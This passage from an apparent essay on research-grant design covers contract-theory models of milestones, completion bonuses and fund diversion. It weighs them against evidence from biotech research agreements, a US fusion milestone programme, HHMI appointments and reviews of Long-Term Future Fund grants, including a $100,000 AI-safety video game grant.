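The lottery is necessary because never extending the budget and always extending it would both invite diversion. If the funder never extended it, a grantee who suffered a late setback could no longer finish and would divert the remaining money. A grantee who was always given an extension could report setbacks forever.

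In the example, 55% of projects finish on time, 18% finish late, and the funder cancels the other 27%. Every grantee here works honestly, so lateness is not evidence of padding. Feng and colleagues similarly argue that some overruns and cancellations of large public projects are unavoidable even under the best contract. Their examples include the Sydney Opera House, which ran ten years late. A funder who cancelled every late project would mostly be punishing grantees for bad luck.

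The terms require the funder to know how often real setbacks happen. A company that has commissioned many similar buildings may have a good idea of this, but a funder of a new kind of experiment probably doesn't. A funder that overestimates how often setbacks happen will set the fixed fee too high, and one that underestimates it will set the fee too low for the work to be worth starting.

The lottery also requires the funder to commit to cancelling the grant when the draw goes against the grantee. After a setback, an honest grantee willing to start again is worth funding, so the funder would rather extend than cancel. Feng and colleagues consider a funder who can't prove that it drew lots fairly. In equilibrium, grantees who receive an extension sometimes divert all of it, just often enough to make the funder indifferent between extending and cancelling. In the example, this happens after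 19% of extensions, and the funder's expected gain drops by a quarter, from about $18,000 to $14,000.

The uncommitted funder in this model initially allows at least as much time as a committed funder would, whereas Bergemann and Hege's uncommitted funder stops too early. A longer initial deadline makes the grantee more likely to finish before the funder has to decide on an extension. Generous deadlines may therefore be a sign that a funder doubts its ability to refuse an extension.

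### When the grantee chooses the deadline

Applicants often propose their own milestones. Senkov (2022), in *Setting Interim Deadlines to Persuade*, asks which ones they would choose if the funder could stop paying at any time. The project again has two stages that only the grantee can observe, but it is worthless unless finished by an external deadline, for example because a competitor is about to release the same product.

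In Senkov's model, the grantee wants funding to last as long as possible and can make a binding promise, before starting, about what to report and when. Senkov justifies treating the promise as binding by citing the contract's terms and the legal consequences of fabricating evidence. The work advances as long as the money arrives, so the conflict is over how long funding lasts rather than how hard the grantee works.

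If the project looks promising, the grantee promises to announce only its completion. This persuades the funder to start, and the grantee may even delay the announcement to collect more money. If the project looks less promising, the funder refuses those terms, so the grantee also sets an interim deadline and promises to disclose on that date if the first stage is still incomplete. The funder would then stop, because too little time would remain for both stages.

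The interim deadline saves the funder money on projects that are unlikely to finish, but it helps the grantee only by persuading the funder to begin. The grantee therefore sets the latest deadline at which the funder will still accept the project.

The funder and the grantee can prefer very different interim deadlines. Suppose each stage takes ten months on average, funding costs $10,000 a month, and a product worth $225,000 must be ready within two years. Without an interim deadline, the funder expects to lose money. The funder prefers a deadline at about eight months, which would make its expected gain $4,700. The grantee sets it at almost 19 months, where the funder's expected gain is zero. If the product were worth more than about $231,000, the grantee would offer no interim deadline at all.

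Senkov gives the grantee all the bargaining power, which he thinks fits markets where many investors compete for a few start-ups. An applicant who depends on one large funder has much less, and that funder could ask for an earlier date. But when a busy grantmaker accepts whatever schedule the applicant proposes, the situation is closer to Senkov's model. The grantmaker should then expect even an applicant who reports honestly to propose a late milestone.

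### Why a bonus might rise instead

In *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (a different paper from the one on hidden commitment), Li (2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion about completion bonuses. In Li's model, the best bonus rises during the research stage and then drops to a low, constant level.

At first, neither the funder nor the researcher knows whether the project is good. The researcher alone bears the burden of the effort, and each period of work may produce a success that everyone can verify. If the project is good, the work may also produce a finding that only the researcher sees, such as a promising test result, and this finding proves that the project is worth continuing.

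Li's worked example begins with a 75% chance that the project is good. Each period of work on a good project has a 50% chance of success and a 10% chance of a finding, while a bad project has a 10% chance of success and never produces a finding. If a period of effort costs the researcher $10,000, the bonus for success is $35,700 in the first period, $36,100 in the second, $36,800 in the third and $20,000 in every later period. A researcher without a finding stops after the third period. One with a finding keeps working, because a 50% chance of $20,000 just covers the $10,000 cost of effort.

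A researcher who makes an early finding can work through the remaining high-bonus periods knowing that success is likely. This prospect is a reason to work in the first period, so a smaller bonus is enough. In the third period, no further high-bonus periods remain, so the bonus alone has to motivate the researcher. If the funder could see findings too, it would pay only the $20,000 bonus after a finding, and the additional motive would disappear. The bonus before a finding would then be $36,800 in all three periods.

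The completion bonus falls over time in Green and Taylor's model but rises in Li's because the researchers face different temptations. Green and Taylor's grantee holds the funder's money and can divert it until the project is finished. Finishing early gives up more months of diversion, so the early bonus must be larger. Li's researcher has no grant money to divert and gains from shirking only by avoiding effort. Most grantees hold the funder's money, so the falling bonus is probably the better guide for grants. The rising bonus fits someone who works unpaid, or at their own expense, in the hope of a reward.

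The rise is also small, at 3% in Li's example, and a flat bonus of $36,800 would keep the researcher working at slightly greater cost to the funder. Li adds that if the researcher could hide a success, a rising bonus would give them a reason to delay reporting it until the bonus was higher.

Li proves that the funder loses nothing by publishing one schedule of bonuses in advance and ignoring reports, which may be a more useful result than the shape of the bonus. A funder might want to pay less after a finding, since a researcher who knows that the project is good needs less encouragement, but the researcher would then keep the finding secret. Under the published schedule, only researchers with a finding continue when the bonus drops, so the funder learns who has one without asking. Green and Taylor's funder does need a report, because in their model a grantee without progress would stay on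 and divert the money.

### Slower work even when everyone sees the progress

A funder who could observe progress directly wouldn't have to worry about false reports, but *Optimal Project Management* (Bonatti, Cetemen and Toikka, 2026) shows that hidden effort would still slow the work.

In their model, everyone can see how far the project is from completion, but progress depends on luck as well as effort. To encourage effort, the funder has to make the grantee's pay depend on progress, which exposes the grantee to that luck. The grantee dislikes risk and must receive compensation for it. Effort therefore costs the funder more than it costs the grantee, by a factor of

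1 + φηrσ²,

where φ now measures how costly effort is, η is the grantee's aversion to risk, r is the interest rate and σ measures how much progress depends on luck. With the parameters that Bonatti and colleagues use for their main graphs, the factor is five.

Because effort is more expensive, the funder asks for less of it at every stage and gives up sooner after bad luck. Bonatti and colleagues compare this project with one where the funder can observe effort, applying the same sequence of lucky and unlucky events to both. The project with hidden effort is less likely to finish, and whenever it does, the other has already finished.

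Hidden effort delays completion but also brings forward cancellation. Bonatti and colleagues cannot say in general which effect on total duration is larger, so the average project does not necessarily last longer. A funder that compared only completed projects would see the delay but miss the projects that were cancelled early.

When the funder can choose the project's goal, hidden effort also leads it to choose a less ambitious one. Some of the resulting loss is therefore work that the funder never requested, which never appears as a missed deadline.

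The slow pace here does not come from padding, since the grantee is truthful and does exactly what the contract asks. The funder can pay for progress as it happens through a series of short contracts, and neither side ever gains by changing the terms, so the parties don't need to trust each other's long-term promises. But those contracts can require the grantee to pay the funder after bad luck, and they assume that the grantee can borrow freely to do so. An individual researcher living on a stipend could neither make those payments nor borrow freely.

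### When people disagree about whether the work succeeded

All the bonuses in these models reward a success that somebody can verify. Green and Taylor allow the grantee to be the only person who knows that the project is finished, as long as the grantee can prove it. Feng and colleagues assume that the funder can verify the finished product on delivery, for example by using the software or occupying the building. In Li's model, a contract can specify what counts as success, and Bonatti and colleagues make all progress public. Senkov's model needs no bonus, but it requires the grantee's announcements to be true.

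A safety funder can check whether it has received a dataset or working software, but specialists may disagree for years about whether a training method makes AI models more honest.

Suppose, in the one-breakthrough example, that a worthless result sometimes passes review and that a rejected claim ends the grant without any other penalty. With m months left, honest work is worth $4,000 × m to the grantee, and the bonus is $40,000 plus that amount. A false claim is then worth more than honest work if its chance of passing is above m/(m + 10). That threshold is about 62% at the start, with 16 months left, and about 17% with two months left. At the deadline, any chance is enough. The falling bonus, which is designed to prevent diversion, is therefore most vulnerable to false claims near the deadline, when an unsuccessful grantee has the least to lose.

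Reviewers can also reject good work. If they accept only 80% of real successes, every bonus or prize has to be 25% larger to keep researchers working, which also makes false claims more attractive.

A funder can avoid the dispute by paying the bonus for something it can check, such as delivery of code and data that others can run. But this rewards delivery regardless of the work's quality. Green and Taylor mention a model by Varas in which the worker can finish faster by lowering quality, and a bonus for speed would make that more tempting.

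A funder can pay a grantee to admit failure, as in Green and Taylor's severance payment, even when there is no finished product. A grantee with $50,000 left and no prospect of success could gain $20,000 by diverting the money. If the funder offered to let the grantee keep $20,000 and return the rest, it would save $30,000 and the grantee would have no reason to pretend the project could still succeed. The funder would have to limit the offer to people it had vetted and who had already worked for some months, or the offer would attract applicants who planned to fail.

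## Evidence from biotech contracts, fusion energy and biomedical grants

Pharmaceutical companies often pay smaller biotechnology firms to do research on a particular drug, and worry that the money will support other work instead. The firm usually has several projects running, some for other sponsors and some of its own, and the same scientists and equipment can serve all of them.

In *Contractibility and the Design of Research Agreements*, Lerner and Malmendier (2008) studied how sponsors protect themselves. Executives they interviewed said that diversion to other projects was a major concern. Diversion has also led to disputes. In 1993 Alkermes sued its partner Cortex Pharmaceuticals, alleging that Cortex was researching a drug in a field where Alkermes had exclusive rights. The Swiss company Ciba-Geigy signed a research agreement with the drug delivery firm ALZA in 1978, but the two clashed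 over ALZA's work with third parties and its scientists' publications, and they ended the collaboration in 1981.

### Why the sponsor asks for the patents

A contract can list the experiments if both sides know which compound they are developing. Otherwise, a court can't easily tell whether an experiment belonged to the project. In Lerner and Malmendier's model, the sponsor sees what the research firm worked on but can't prove it. The firm chooses between narrow work, which serves the sponsor's product, and broad work, which builds the firm's scientific reputation and leads to other discoveries.

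Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sponsor pays $1 million for the research. Narrow work leads to a product worth $3 million to the sponsor, and broad work to one worth $1.2 million. The firm gains reputation and side discoveries worth $500,000 from narrow work and $1.5 million from broad work. If the firm is free to choose, it does the broad work, and the sponsor gains only $200,000.

If the sponsor now has the right to stop at the halfway point and take all the intellectual property when it does, stopping would give it only half of the product's value, because another partner would have to finish the work. The sponsor could also use the side discoveries, but they are worth only a fifth as much to it as to the firm.

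After broad work, the sponsor would get $1.2 million by continuing, but only $600,000 from the product and $300,000 from the side discoveries by stopping. It would therefore rather continue, and the firm knows this. The contract therefore requires the sponsor to pay another $300,000 if it continues. This makes stopping after broad work at least as attractive as continuing, and if the sponsor stops, the firm loses everything it had hoped to gain. After narrow work, the sponsor continues because it gets $2.7 million by doing so and only $1.6 million by stopping.

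| Contract | What the firm does | Sponsor's net gain | Firm's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contract can specify the work | Narrow work | $2.0M | $0.5M |
| Sponsor cannot stop | Broad work | $0.2M | $1.5M |
| Sponsor can stop, but the firm keeps its side discoveries | Narrow work | about $1.0M | about $1.5M |
| Sponsor can stop and take all the rights | Narrow work | $1.7M | $0.8M |

Transferring the rights saves the sponsor a lot of money. If the firm could keep its side discoveries after a termination, broad work would still be worth $1.5 million to it, and the sponsor would have to offer slightly more than $1 million for continuing.

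Neither side has to trust the other's promises in this arrangement. The extra payment makes the sponsor willing to stop after broad work, and the value of the finished product makes it willing to continue after narrow work. If a sponsor would gain by stopping even after good work, the contract can include a fee for stopping.

A firm with plenty of cash could instead agree to pay the sponsor after a termination, which works like a clawback and gives the sponsor less need for the patents. Lerner and Malmendier therefore expect vague research plans to be linked to this kind of contract mainly among firms that are short of cash.

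### What the contracts contain

Lerner and Malmendier tested these predictions on 580 agreements signed between 1980 and 2001. Most came from research firms' regulatory filings, collected by Recombinant Capital, a consulting firm that tracks the industry. The parties had not specified a lead product in 37% of the agreements, and in another 11% it was unclear whether they had.

Almost every agreement allowed at least one party to terminate it, but usually only after a specific event, such as a bankruptcy or takeover. In about 39% of the agreements, the sponsor had what Lerner and Malmendier treat as an unconditional right to terminate. They include the right to terminate for breach of contract, because a sponsor can terminate first and leave the research firm to challenge the decision in court. Only 11% of the agreements gave the sponsor both such a right and broad intellectual property rights.

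That combination appeared in 15% of the agreements that specified no product and in 9% of the others. With controls for the date, the type of product, the firm's finances and several other characteristics, its odds were 97% higher when the agreement specified no product.

A sponsor might also want the right to stop a project because it is unsure how good the researchers are. But a sponsor that finds its team is weak has little use for the team's other discoveries. Lerner and Malmendier find that when the product is unspecified, contracts are more likely to combine the right to stop with rights to the intellectual property, but no more likely to include the right to stop alone, which supports their explanation.

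The evidence on cash is weaker. The link is statistically significant among research firms with below-median income. Among richer firms it is about half as large and not significant, but the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. Lerner and Malmendier also can't rule out that firms without a developed product accept harsher terms because they have less bargaining power.

The research firms had opportunities to divert money because the median firm had signed four other research agreements in the previous three years, three of them in overlapping technologies. Their scientists' interests may also have differed from the sponsors'. In a random sample of 100 agreements, the research firms' patents cited an average of 26.9 non-patent sources, mostly scientific articles, compared with 13.7 for the sponsors' patents.

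None of these figures, including the 11% and the 15%, measures how often firms diverted money. A sponsor may insist on a clause because diversion is common, or because it is rare but very expensive. If the clause works, it should also reduce diversion in the contracts that contain it. To estimate the rate of misuse, an auditor would have to trace spending in a sample of grants chosen without regard to suspicion. Audits prompted by complaints can show that misuse happens, but the share of complaints that are proven is a poor guide to how often ordinary grantees misuse money.

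Much AI safety research resembles the agreements without a specified product, because the researcher can't list the decisive experiments in advance. But 85% of sponsors in those agreements lacked the full combination of rights. Lerner and Malmendier also excluded agreements with universities and non-profits, which do much of the research that safety funders support.

The conflict may be milder in safety research. A drug company gains little from a scientific article that doesn't help its product, while a foundation may be glad to have paid for one. The foundation also has less to take away, since it can't take a researcher's reputation and usually has no product to sell. It could require a grantee whose funding ends early to hand over code, data and unfinished results to another team. That would matter to a grantee who hoped to publish first, but hardly at all to one who had done no work.

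### Paying fusion companies for milestones

The US Department of Energy has tried paying for milestones on a large scale. In September 2022 it launched a programme to help private companies design fusion power plants, which would produce electricity by fusing light atoms. Hsu, Wurzel and Subramanian, who all worked on the programme at the department, describe it in *Retrospective on the Design and Implementation of the Milestone-Based Fusion Development Program* (2026). Hsu and Wurzel now have financial interests in some of the companies, and Subramanian's employer has some of them as clients. These ties may have influenced their complaints about the department's demands on the companies.

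Each company agrees with the department on a list of milestones and a fixed payment for each. The company does the work with its own money and submits a report, which the department checks, often with help from outside experts. The department pays only after confirming that the company met the milestone, and it covers less than half of the estimated cost.

Under these terms the department doesn't have to track how the company spends its money. The company gives only a rough estimate of what each milestone will cost and doesn't have to account for individual expenses afterwards. It can't divert a payment it hasn't received, and if it reaches the milestone for less than expected, it keeps the difference. The department instead risks paying for a milestone that was too easy or that the company didn't really meet.

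Some milestones were simple to check. A company could show bank statements to prove it had enough cash, submit a licence application, or hold an agreed number of meetings with local residents. Technical milestones took more thought. If a company promised to build and test a magnet, department staff pressed it to say what performance the magnet had to reach. They asked each company what results would make it confident enough to proceed.

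The department had expected to choose three to five companies but selected eight, with $50 million available for the first 18 months. Hsu and Wurzel had argued for giving smaller amounts to more companies at first, so that the strongest could emerge before larger sums became available. The table shows how much the department had committed and paid by September 2026, and the equity each company had raised from investors.

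| Company | Committed | Paid | Private equity raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFS | $33.1M | $9.7M | $3,908M |
| Zap Energy | $17.8M | $4.0M | $324M |
| Thea Energy | $13.7M | $3.0M | $130M |
| Xcimer Energy | $13.5M | $8.5M | $165M |
| Realta Fusion | $12.5M | $3.1M | $45M |
| Type One Energy | $9.5M | $3.0M | $175M |
| Tokamak Energy | $7.5M | $3.0M | $274M |
| Focused Energy | $7.5M | $2.2M | $267M |
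| Total | $115.1M | $36.5M | $5,288M |

The department had therefore paid about 32% of what it had committed. Some of the remaining work may not have been due yet, and the department was slow to review reports and pay, so the unpaid 68% doesn't measure how many milestones the companies missed. Hsu and colleagues don't count the milestones met or missed, but they report that most companies had received confirmation of their early plant designs and technology plans, the main deliverables for the first 18 months. The companies were still finishing this stage more than two years after signing their agreements.

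### How the milestones shrank

The companies and the department agreed on a first set of milestones within one or two months, but the legal terms took much longer. The department's contracting officers began with standard conditions for government contracts, which gave the government extensive rights over inventions and data. The companies, which were supplying most of the money, refused these conditions. After six months the two sides were deadlocked, and the Secretary of Energy's office had to step in. The two sides signed the last agreements in June 2024, about a year after the department had chosen the companies.

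By then, many companies had cut the technical scope of their milestones. They still intended to do the research, but the government could gain rights over inventions from federally funded milestones, so some companies moved their more valuable work outside the programme. A funder that looked only at the milestones would have underestimated the companies' ambition.

The fusion companies chose narrower milestones because the conditions attached to the money were unattractive, whereas the applicant in Senkov's model makes a milestone easy by choosing a late deadline to keep the money coming. An AI safety start-up might also choose narrower milestones if a funder asked for rights to its software, or if it had to discuss an unpublished method with outside reviewers who worked for competitors.

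Milestone reviews, payments and changes to agreements were slow too, often taking months. The department had trouble finding expert reviewers without conflicts of interest, because many people in the field already worked with one of the companies. Several companies complained that reviewers asked broad questions beyond the agreed criteria, and that the department delayed its decision until the companies had answered. Most companies nevertheless found the experts' advice extremely valuable.

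Hsu and colleagues don't estimate the dollar cost of this administration, but the time alone would rule it out for most safety grants. The department committed an average of about $14 million per company, and its smallest commitment, $7.5 million, exceeded the $5 million maximum in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical safety research. A year of negotiation might be tolerable for sums that large, but it would make no sense for a researcher asking for six months of salary.

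Much of the delay was avoidable, though. Hsu and colleagues think the department should have worked out a draft agreement with the industry before inviting applications. They also suggest that future programmes start from the agreement the companies eventually accepted. A safety funder could publish a short standard contract and spend its time on the few milestones that need expert judgement. It could also promise to decide within a fixed number of days, as the fusion agreements do for some decisions. The department has 45 days to rule on requests to do research or manufacture outside the United States, and a manufacturing request counts as approved if the department doesn't object in time.

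### Why the companies would have worked anyway

It is hard to tell whether the payments made the companies work harder. CFS, the largest of the eight, had raised more than $2 billion before it joined, and its investors had since brought the total to $3.9 billion. The $9.7 million it had received from the department was about 0.25% of that. Even without the department's money, CFS had to make progress on its reactor to satisfy investors and have something to sell.

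The timing supports the same conclusion. When the companies signed their agreements in 2024, many had already completed, or nearly completed, many of their early milestones, so they had done this work before the department was bound to pay for it. They had presumably expected the money, though, so the prospect of payment may have had some influence.

The department's approval seems to have helped companies apart from the payments. Investors find fusion research hard to judge, and a review by government experts gives them some reassurance. Thea Energy raised $100 million after the department confirmed its early plant design, and CFS raised another $1 billion after the department confirmed a successful magnet test. Some companies asked to join without being paid. The department considered this for two applicants that had narrowly missed selection, but could not get approval, partly because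 staff would have spent time on companies outside the funded programme.

Hsu and colleagues report that since being selected, the eight companies had raised more than $25 of private money for every federal dollar committed, or more than $7 excluding CFS, but say they can't prove the programme caused this. Companies that impressed government reviewers would probably have impressed investors as well, and a successful magnet test is good news to investors whether or not the department certifies it.

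The programme is therefore weak evidence that milestone payments motivate people who would otherwise divert money or stop working. It is better evidence that a funder can write testable milestones for difficult technical work, and that independent confirmation of meeting them can help the recipient raise money elsewhere. A safety researcher looking for a second funder might also value such confirmation, particularly from people with the expertise to tell a real result from a superficial one.

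But most safety grantees have no investors to pay for months or years of work in advance. If a safety funder paid this way without offering an advance, it would mostly attract grantees who already had money and therefore had other reasons to finish.

The department also had trouble promising later funding, which its call for applications made conditional on meeting the early milestones and on Congress providing the money, which it does one year at a time. This uncertainty made it hard for both sides to plan the next milestones. An earlier NASA programme for commercial spacecraft, a partial model for the fusion programme, had all $500 million available from the start. Its former manager, who now advises the fusion programme, has repeatedly said how much this helped with planning and with reassuring private investors. A foundation that has already set the money aside can offer the same assurance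 more easily than a government department.

### The general case for stages

Carnehl and colleagues recommend staged grants to get researchers to use their funding productively. They base this mainly on models, including Green and Taylor's model with two deadlines, so the recommendation has much less field evidence behind it than its prominence in their review might suggest. They also point out that the funder in those models can pay more for better results, which grants rarely do. Without such payments, a funder may not be able to achieve what the models predict. Future grants can partly substitute for the payments if their size or terms depend on past performance.

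The threat to end a grant early may also help the funder choose the right people. Carnehl and colleagues describe a model by Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk in which applicants know how good their projects are, but the funder finds out only after it has paid. The funder announces a standard and asks applicants whether they meet it. Everyone who says yes goes on a shortlist, along with some of those who say no. The funder picks a winner from the list at random and punishes a winner who is found to have lied, for instance by ending the grant or barring them from applying again.

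Shortlisting people who admit that they fall below the standard gives them a small chance of winning honestly, and so a reason to tell the truth, as long as the punishment for lying is serious enough. If they had no chance, they would have nothing to lose by lying. Ending a grant is a serious punishment for a researcher who needs the money to do work they care about, but it does little to somebody who wanted the prestige of winning and already has it.

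Inspections can replace some of the missing rewards. In a model by Ball and Knoepfle, the funder can't vary its payments over time, but it can pay for an inspection that reveals whether the researcher has been working. If work makes a breakthrough more likely, the best plan is to inspect at regular intervals. If work prevents something from going wrong, inspections should come at random times so that the researcher can't predict them. Most research grants are closer to the first case, but a grant to keep a safety test running without errors would be closer to the second.

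This evidence doesn't establish how often a funder should ask for results. Frequent demands can push researchers towards projects that reliably produce something to report. Hill and Stein, whose work Carnehl and colleagues cite, found a related effect in structural biology, where scientists work out the shapes of molecules. Projects with more potential attracted more competition, and researchers finished them faster but did them less well. The pressure came from rivals rather than funders, but researchers facing a funder's deadline could also rush their work.

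### Long grants and tolerance for failure

The best-known evidence for patient funding comes from biomedical research. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared investigators at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder, with similarly accomplished scientists on grants from the National Institutes of Health, the main US government funder of medical research.

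During the study period, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute supported people rather than specific projects. It appointed scientists for five years at a time, let them change direction, and was lenient about early failure. If it decided not to renew an appointment, it phased out the funding. A standard grant from the National Institutes of Health lasted three to five years and supported a project described in advance, and a scientist with little to show at the end would struggle to renew it.

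Howard Hughes picks exceptional scientists, so simply comparing them with other scientists would be misleading. Azoulay and colleagues drew their control group from scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards but had not received a Howard Hughes appointment. They used each scientist's record to estimate how likely that person had been to receive one. They then gave more weight to the controls who had looked like strong candidates, so that the two groups had similar records before the appointments. Finally, they compared how each group's output changed afterwards, which removes the effect of any constant difference between the groups, such as a lasting gap in talent.

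Appointment as a Howard Hughes investigator increased the number of articles a scientist published by an estimated 39%, and the number among the most cited 1% by 96%. These estimates imply that appointment also made an article about 40% more likely to be in the top 1%. The investigators moved into new topics more often and had more flops, which Azoulay and colleagues defined as articles cited less than the scientist's least successful earlier work, after adjusting for the articles' age.

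The increase in both hits and flops is consistent with the security of a long appointment encouraging people to take risks. It also fits the theoretical case for tolerating early failure that Manso, one of the study's co-authors, had already made. The results are a problem for a funder that treats every change of topic as diversion, because some of the scientists who did best changed topics in ways that a strict milestone agreement would have forbidden.

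The comparison can't fully correct for selection. The weights make the groups similar on what appears in a scientist's record, such as earlier publications, but the institute's reviewers may also have known about a promising unpublished result or heard from colleagues that someone was about to make a breakthrough. If they chose people whose work was about to take off, those people's output would have risen faster than the controls' even without the appointment, and comparing changes over time wouldn't remove that difference.

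Besides more time, Howard Hughes gave its investigators generous funding, a prestigious title and advice from leading scientists, any of which could have contributed to the results. The study therefore doesn't show what would happen if a funder kept its grants the same size and only doubled their length or stopped asking for milestones.

A survey of US professors by Myers and Tham, which Carnehl and colleagues also discuss, found that longer grants made professors more willing to pursue risky projects, but only if they had long-term job security. A professor whose contract ends in two years may need publications by then, even if the grant lasts longer. The survey also found that larger grants led professors to put more resources into existing projects rather than start new ones.

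Many safety researchers, including those who live from one grant to the next, have no such security. An extra year of funding might not lead them to take on riskier work if they expect their next application to depend on what they publish under the current grant. A believable promise of further support after an honest failure could matter more to them than the length of the grant.

The Howard Hughes investigators were also already accomplished, and administrators at their institutions watched how they spent the money. A funder knows much less about a newcomer with no published work and no employer. Early evidence of progress is more useful in that case, because the funder needs to find out whether the person can do research at all. With an established team, the funder learns less from an early milestone and risks discouraging the kind of work it chose the team to do.

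A funder can tolerate failed research without letting grantees spend the grant on private purposes. It can ask them to account for the money every few months without requiring a positive result, and let them change topic as long as they explain why. It could threaten to stop funding only those who don't account for the money or have done no work, and wait several years before judging the research itself. It may still be hard to tell an idle researcher from an unlucky one, but notebooks, code and records of failed experiments usually give the funder more evidence than the final result alone.

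## The Long-Term Future Fund's $100,000 video game grant and the dispute over monitoring

In July 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund gave Lone Pine Games $100,000 to develop and market a video game meant to explain the stop button problem in AI safety. The problem is that an AI system with a goal may try to prevent people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. The fund makes mostly small grants, many of them to individuals and new projects concerned with AI risk. It belongs to EA Funds, a set of donor-supported funds connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.

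Almost two years later, Nicolae (2024), in *Review of Past Grants*, looked for the game and found no mention of it online apart from the fund's own record of the grant. The company had released one earlier game, a city-building simulator, in 2020, and stopped developing it in 2023. The fund manager who had been the application's main evaluator replied that the company didn't seem to have done much with the grant, though it might still publish something. The manager probably wouldn't make the grant again, partly because so little had come of it and partly because the fund had approved it at the peak of the 2022 funding boom, when good opportunities were hard to find.

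Nicolae also doubted that the game would have been worth $100,000 if it had been released. A milestone would have done little to address this complaint, because it is much easier to check whether a game exists than to establish its effect on players. Participants in the discussion disagreed about the effect of a far more successful game on a similar theme, which had attracted 450,000 players in its first 11 days. One fund manager knew of nobody who had started working on AI safety because of it, while another participant knew several people who had picked up safety ideas from it.

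Other readers asked what follow-up there had been, whether the fund had paid the grant in stages, and whether it could recover money from a business that had produced nothing.

### Reports, stages and clawback

A manager at the fund answered mostly in general terms, to avoid disclosing details without the company's agreement. Every grantee signs an agreement that covers the purpose of the grant, record-keeping, prohibited uses and when the fund may take money back. Grantees send a progress report every six months, and the fund consults these reports when a grantee applies for more money.

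The fund did not pay Lone Pine's grant in stages, as it had with other grants, though the manager thought that might have been a good idea. For a similar grant in future, the fund would probably try to tie payments to concrete criteria. But agreeing on the criteria could easily double the time it takes to evaluate an application, and the manager wasn't sure they would be worth the extra time.

The fund had no later instalment to withhold, so it could respond to a poor report only by rejecting the next application or trying to recover the money. Rejection would probably matter little to a game studio, which may never want AI safety money again.

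Recovering the money was difficult too. The fund often includes unsatisfactory progress among the grounds for clawback, but the manager was nervous about using that clause unless both sides had agreed in advance what satisfactory progress meant. The manager would be much more comfortable recovering money that a grantee had spent on something other than the grant's purpose. A grantee who knew of this reluctance could mostly ignore the progress clause. Defining progress in advance would have made the clause more credible, but it requires the same negotiation that makes staged grants burdensome.

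One reader proposed a simpler test, which was whether a grantee who delivered nothing had at least spent a reasonable amount of time trying. If not, the reader argued, the fund should treat the grant as money spent on an unauthorised purpose. For $100,000, the reader suggested about five to six months of full-time work. The manager found this sensible and believed that the company had worked the hours it promised, but would be much more inclined to recover the money if that turned out to be wrong.

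The manager did not explain the basis for the belief. The test also requires both sides to agree on a number, and even people who weren't negotiating with each other came up with different ones. The main evaluator had estimated that $100,000 buys only two to five months of a competent software engineer's time at market rates. A developer who worked for three months and then gave up would have done enough by the evaluator's estimate but not by the reader's.

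A game is easier to fund in stages than most research. The fund could have paid half the grant at the start and the rest after trying a working prototype. If no prototype had appeared, the fund would have kept $50,000 without having to decide whether the developer had been dishonest, unlucky or slow.

Whether this is worthwhile depends a lot on the grant's size. Suppose an evaluation normally takes 20 hours and an hour of staff time costs $150, so doubling the evaluation adds $3,000. Suppose too that the fund holds back half of each grant and keeps it if the grantee misses the milestone. These numbers are invented, but a manager, quoting from memory in 2024, put the fund's median grant at about $33,000.

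| Grant | Amount held back | Chance of a missed milestone at which staging pays for itself | The same, if an hour of staff time is worth $750 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $50,000 | 6% | 30% |
| $33,000 | $16,500 | 18% | 91% |
| $10,000 | $5,000 | 60% | Never |

The last column describes a fund with plenty of money and too few evaluators, where spending 20 hours on milestones leaves 20 fewer hours for finding another good grant. That was roughly the fund's position in 2022, so the decision not to stage the grant was more defensible then than it looks now. The calculation omits the time needed to check the milestone, as well as any extra effort that the prospect of a second payment might produce, which would favour staging. But for a $100,000 grant with a product that somebody can open and play, staging would probably have been worth a few days of work even when the fund had plenty of money.

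### Why a missing game is weak evidence of diversion

Nothing in the public discussion shows that Lone Pine diverted the grant. The manager, the only person with access to the fund's information who commented on the company's conduct, believed it had worked the promised hours. Lone Pine also had little reason to pad the work under these terms, since a delay would not have brought it another payment.

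How much a missing product should raise suspicion depends on how often honest developers also fail to deliver. Suppose that one grantee in ten diverts the money and produces nothing, and that 60% of honest projects of this kind produce nothing either. Among 100 grantees, ten diverters and 54 honest people would end up empty-handed, so 84% of those with nothing to show would be honest. If only 10% of honest projects failed, nine honest people would be empty-handed, and a missing product would point to diversion slightly more often than not. (Both sets of numbers are invented and describe no actual group of grantees.)

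The grant's main evaluator thought that producing nothing was the default outcome for early-stage entrepreneurial projects, and compared the grant to investments in software start-ups. A reader disagreed, accepting that nobody can predict whether digital content will become popular but arguing that a grantee who is paid to make it should nearly always produce it. The reader thought a pattern of missing products would suggest that the fund was choosing grantees badly, which is a different problem from diversion and has a different remedy.

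Evidence about the work would do more to settle the dispute than either side's general expectations. Dated versions of the code, a half-finished prototype or invoices from artists would show that somebody had tried to build a game, even if it was never good enough to release. The fund could have asked for these without setting a milestone.

### What reviewers have counted

Nicolae reported finding numerous other disappointing grants, many of them worse, to people who made digital content, wanted to change careers or did independent research. The post didn't list them, and a manager asked for the list to compare it with the fund's internal progress reports. Without that list, nobody can tell how common such cases were or whether the reports would have explained them.

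*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) is the best public count and covers the grant rounds of November 2018 and April 2019. At least two years after each grant, Sempere searched Google and two online forums popular in the field for signs of what the grantee had done.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
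| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest. Of the other 23, eleven did at least as well as expected. If all six grants with very little information had also gone well, the number would be seventeen, so the success rate by this standard is between 48% and 74%. The range is wider when measured in dollars, because those six grants account for 36% of the money.

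One success was a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. His videos had averaged about 20,000 views when he received the grant, and the nine he made over the following two years averaged 107,000. Grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed tended to do better, but a good track record did not guarantee success, since Lone Pine had already finished and released a game.

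Sempere judged each grant by whether it achieved its stated purpose, or something similarly valuable after a change of plan, so these figures don't measure diversion. A grantee who moved to a better project without permission could count as a success, while hard work on a bad idea would count as a failure. A public search also misses a lot. Sempere at first took a lack of information as a bad sign, but after following up on some grants found that people had produced unpublished or hard-to-find work.

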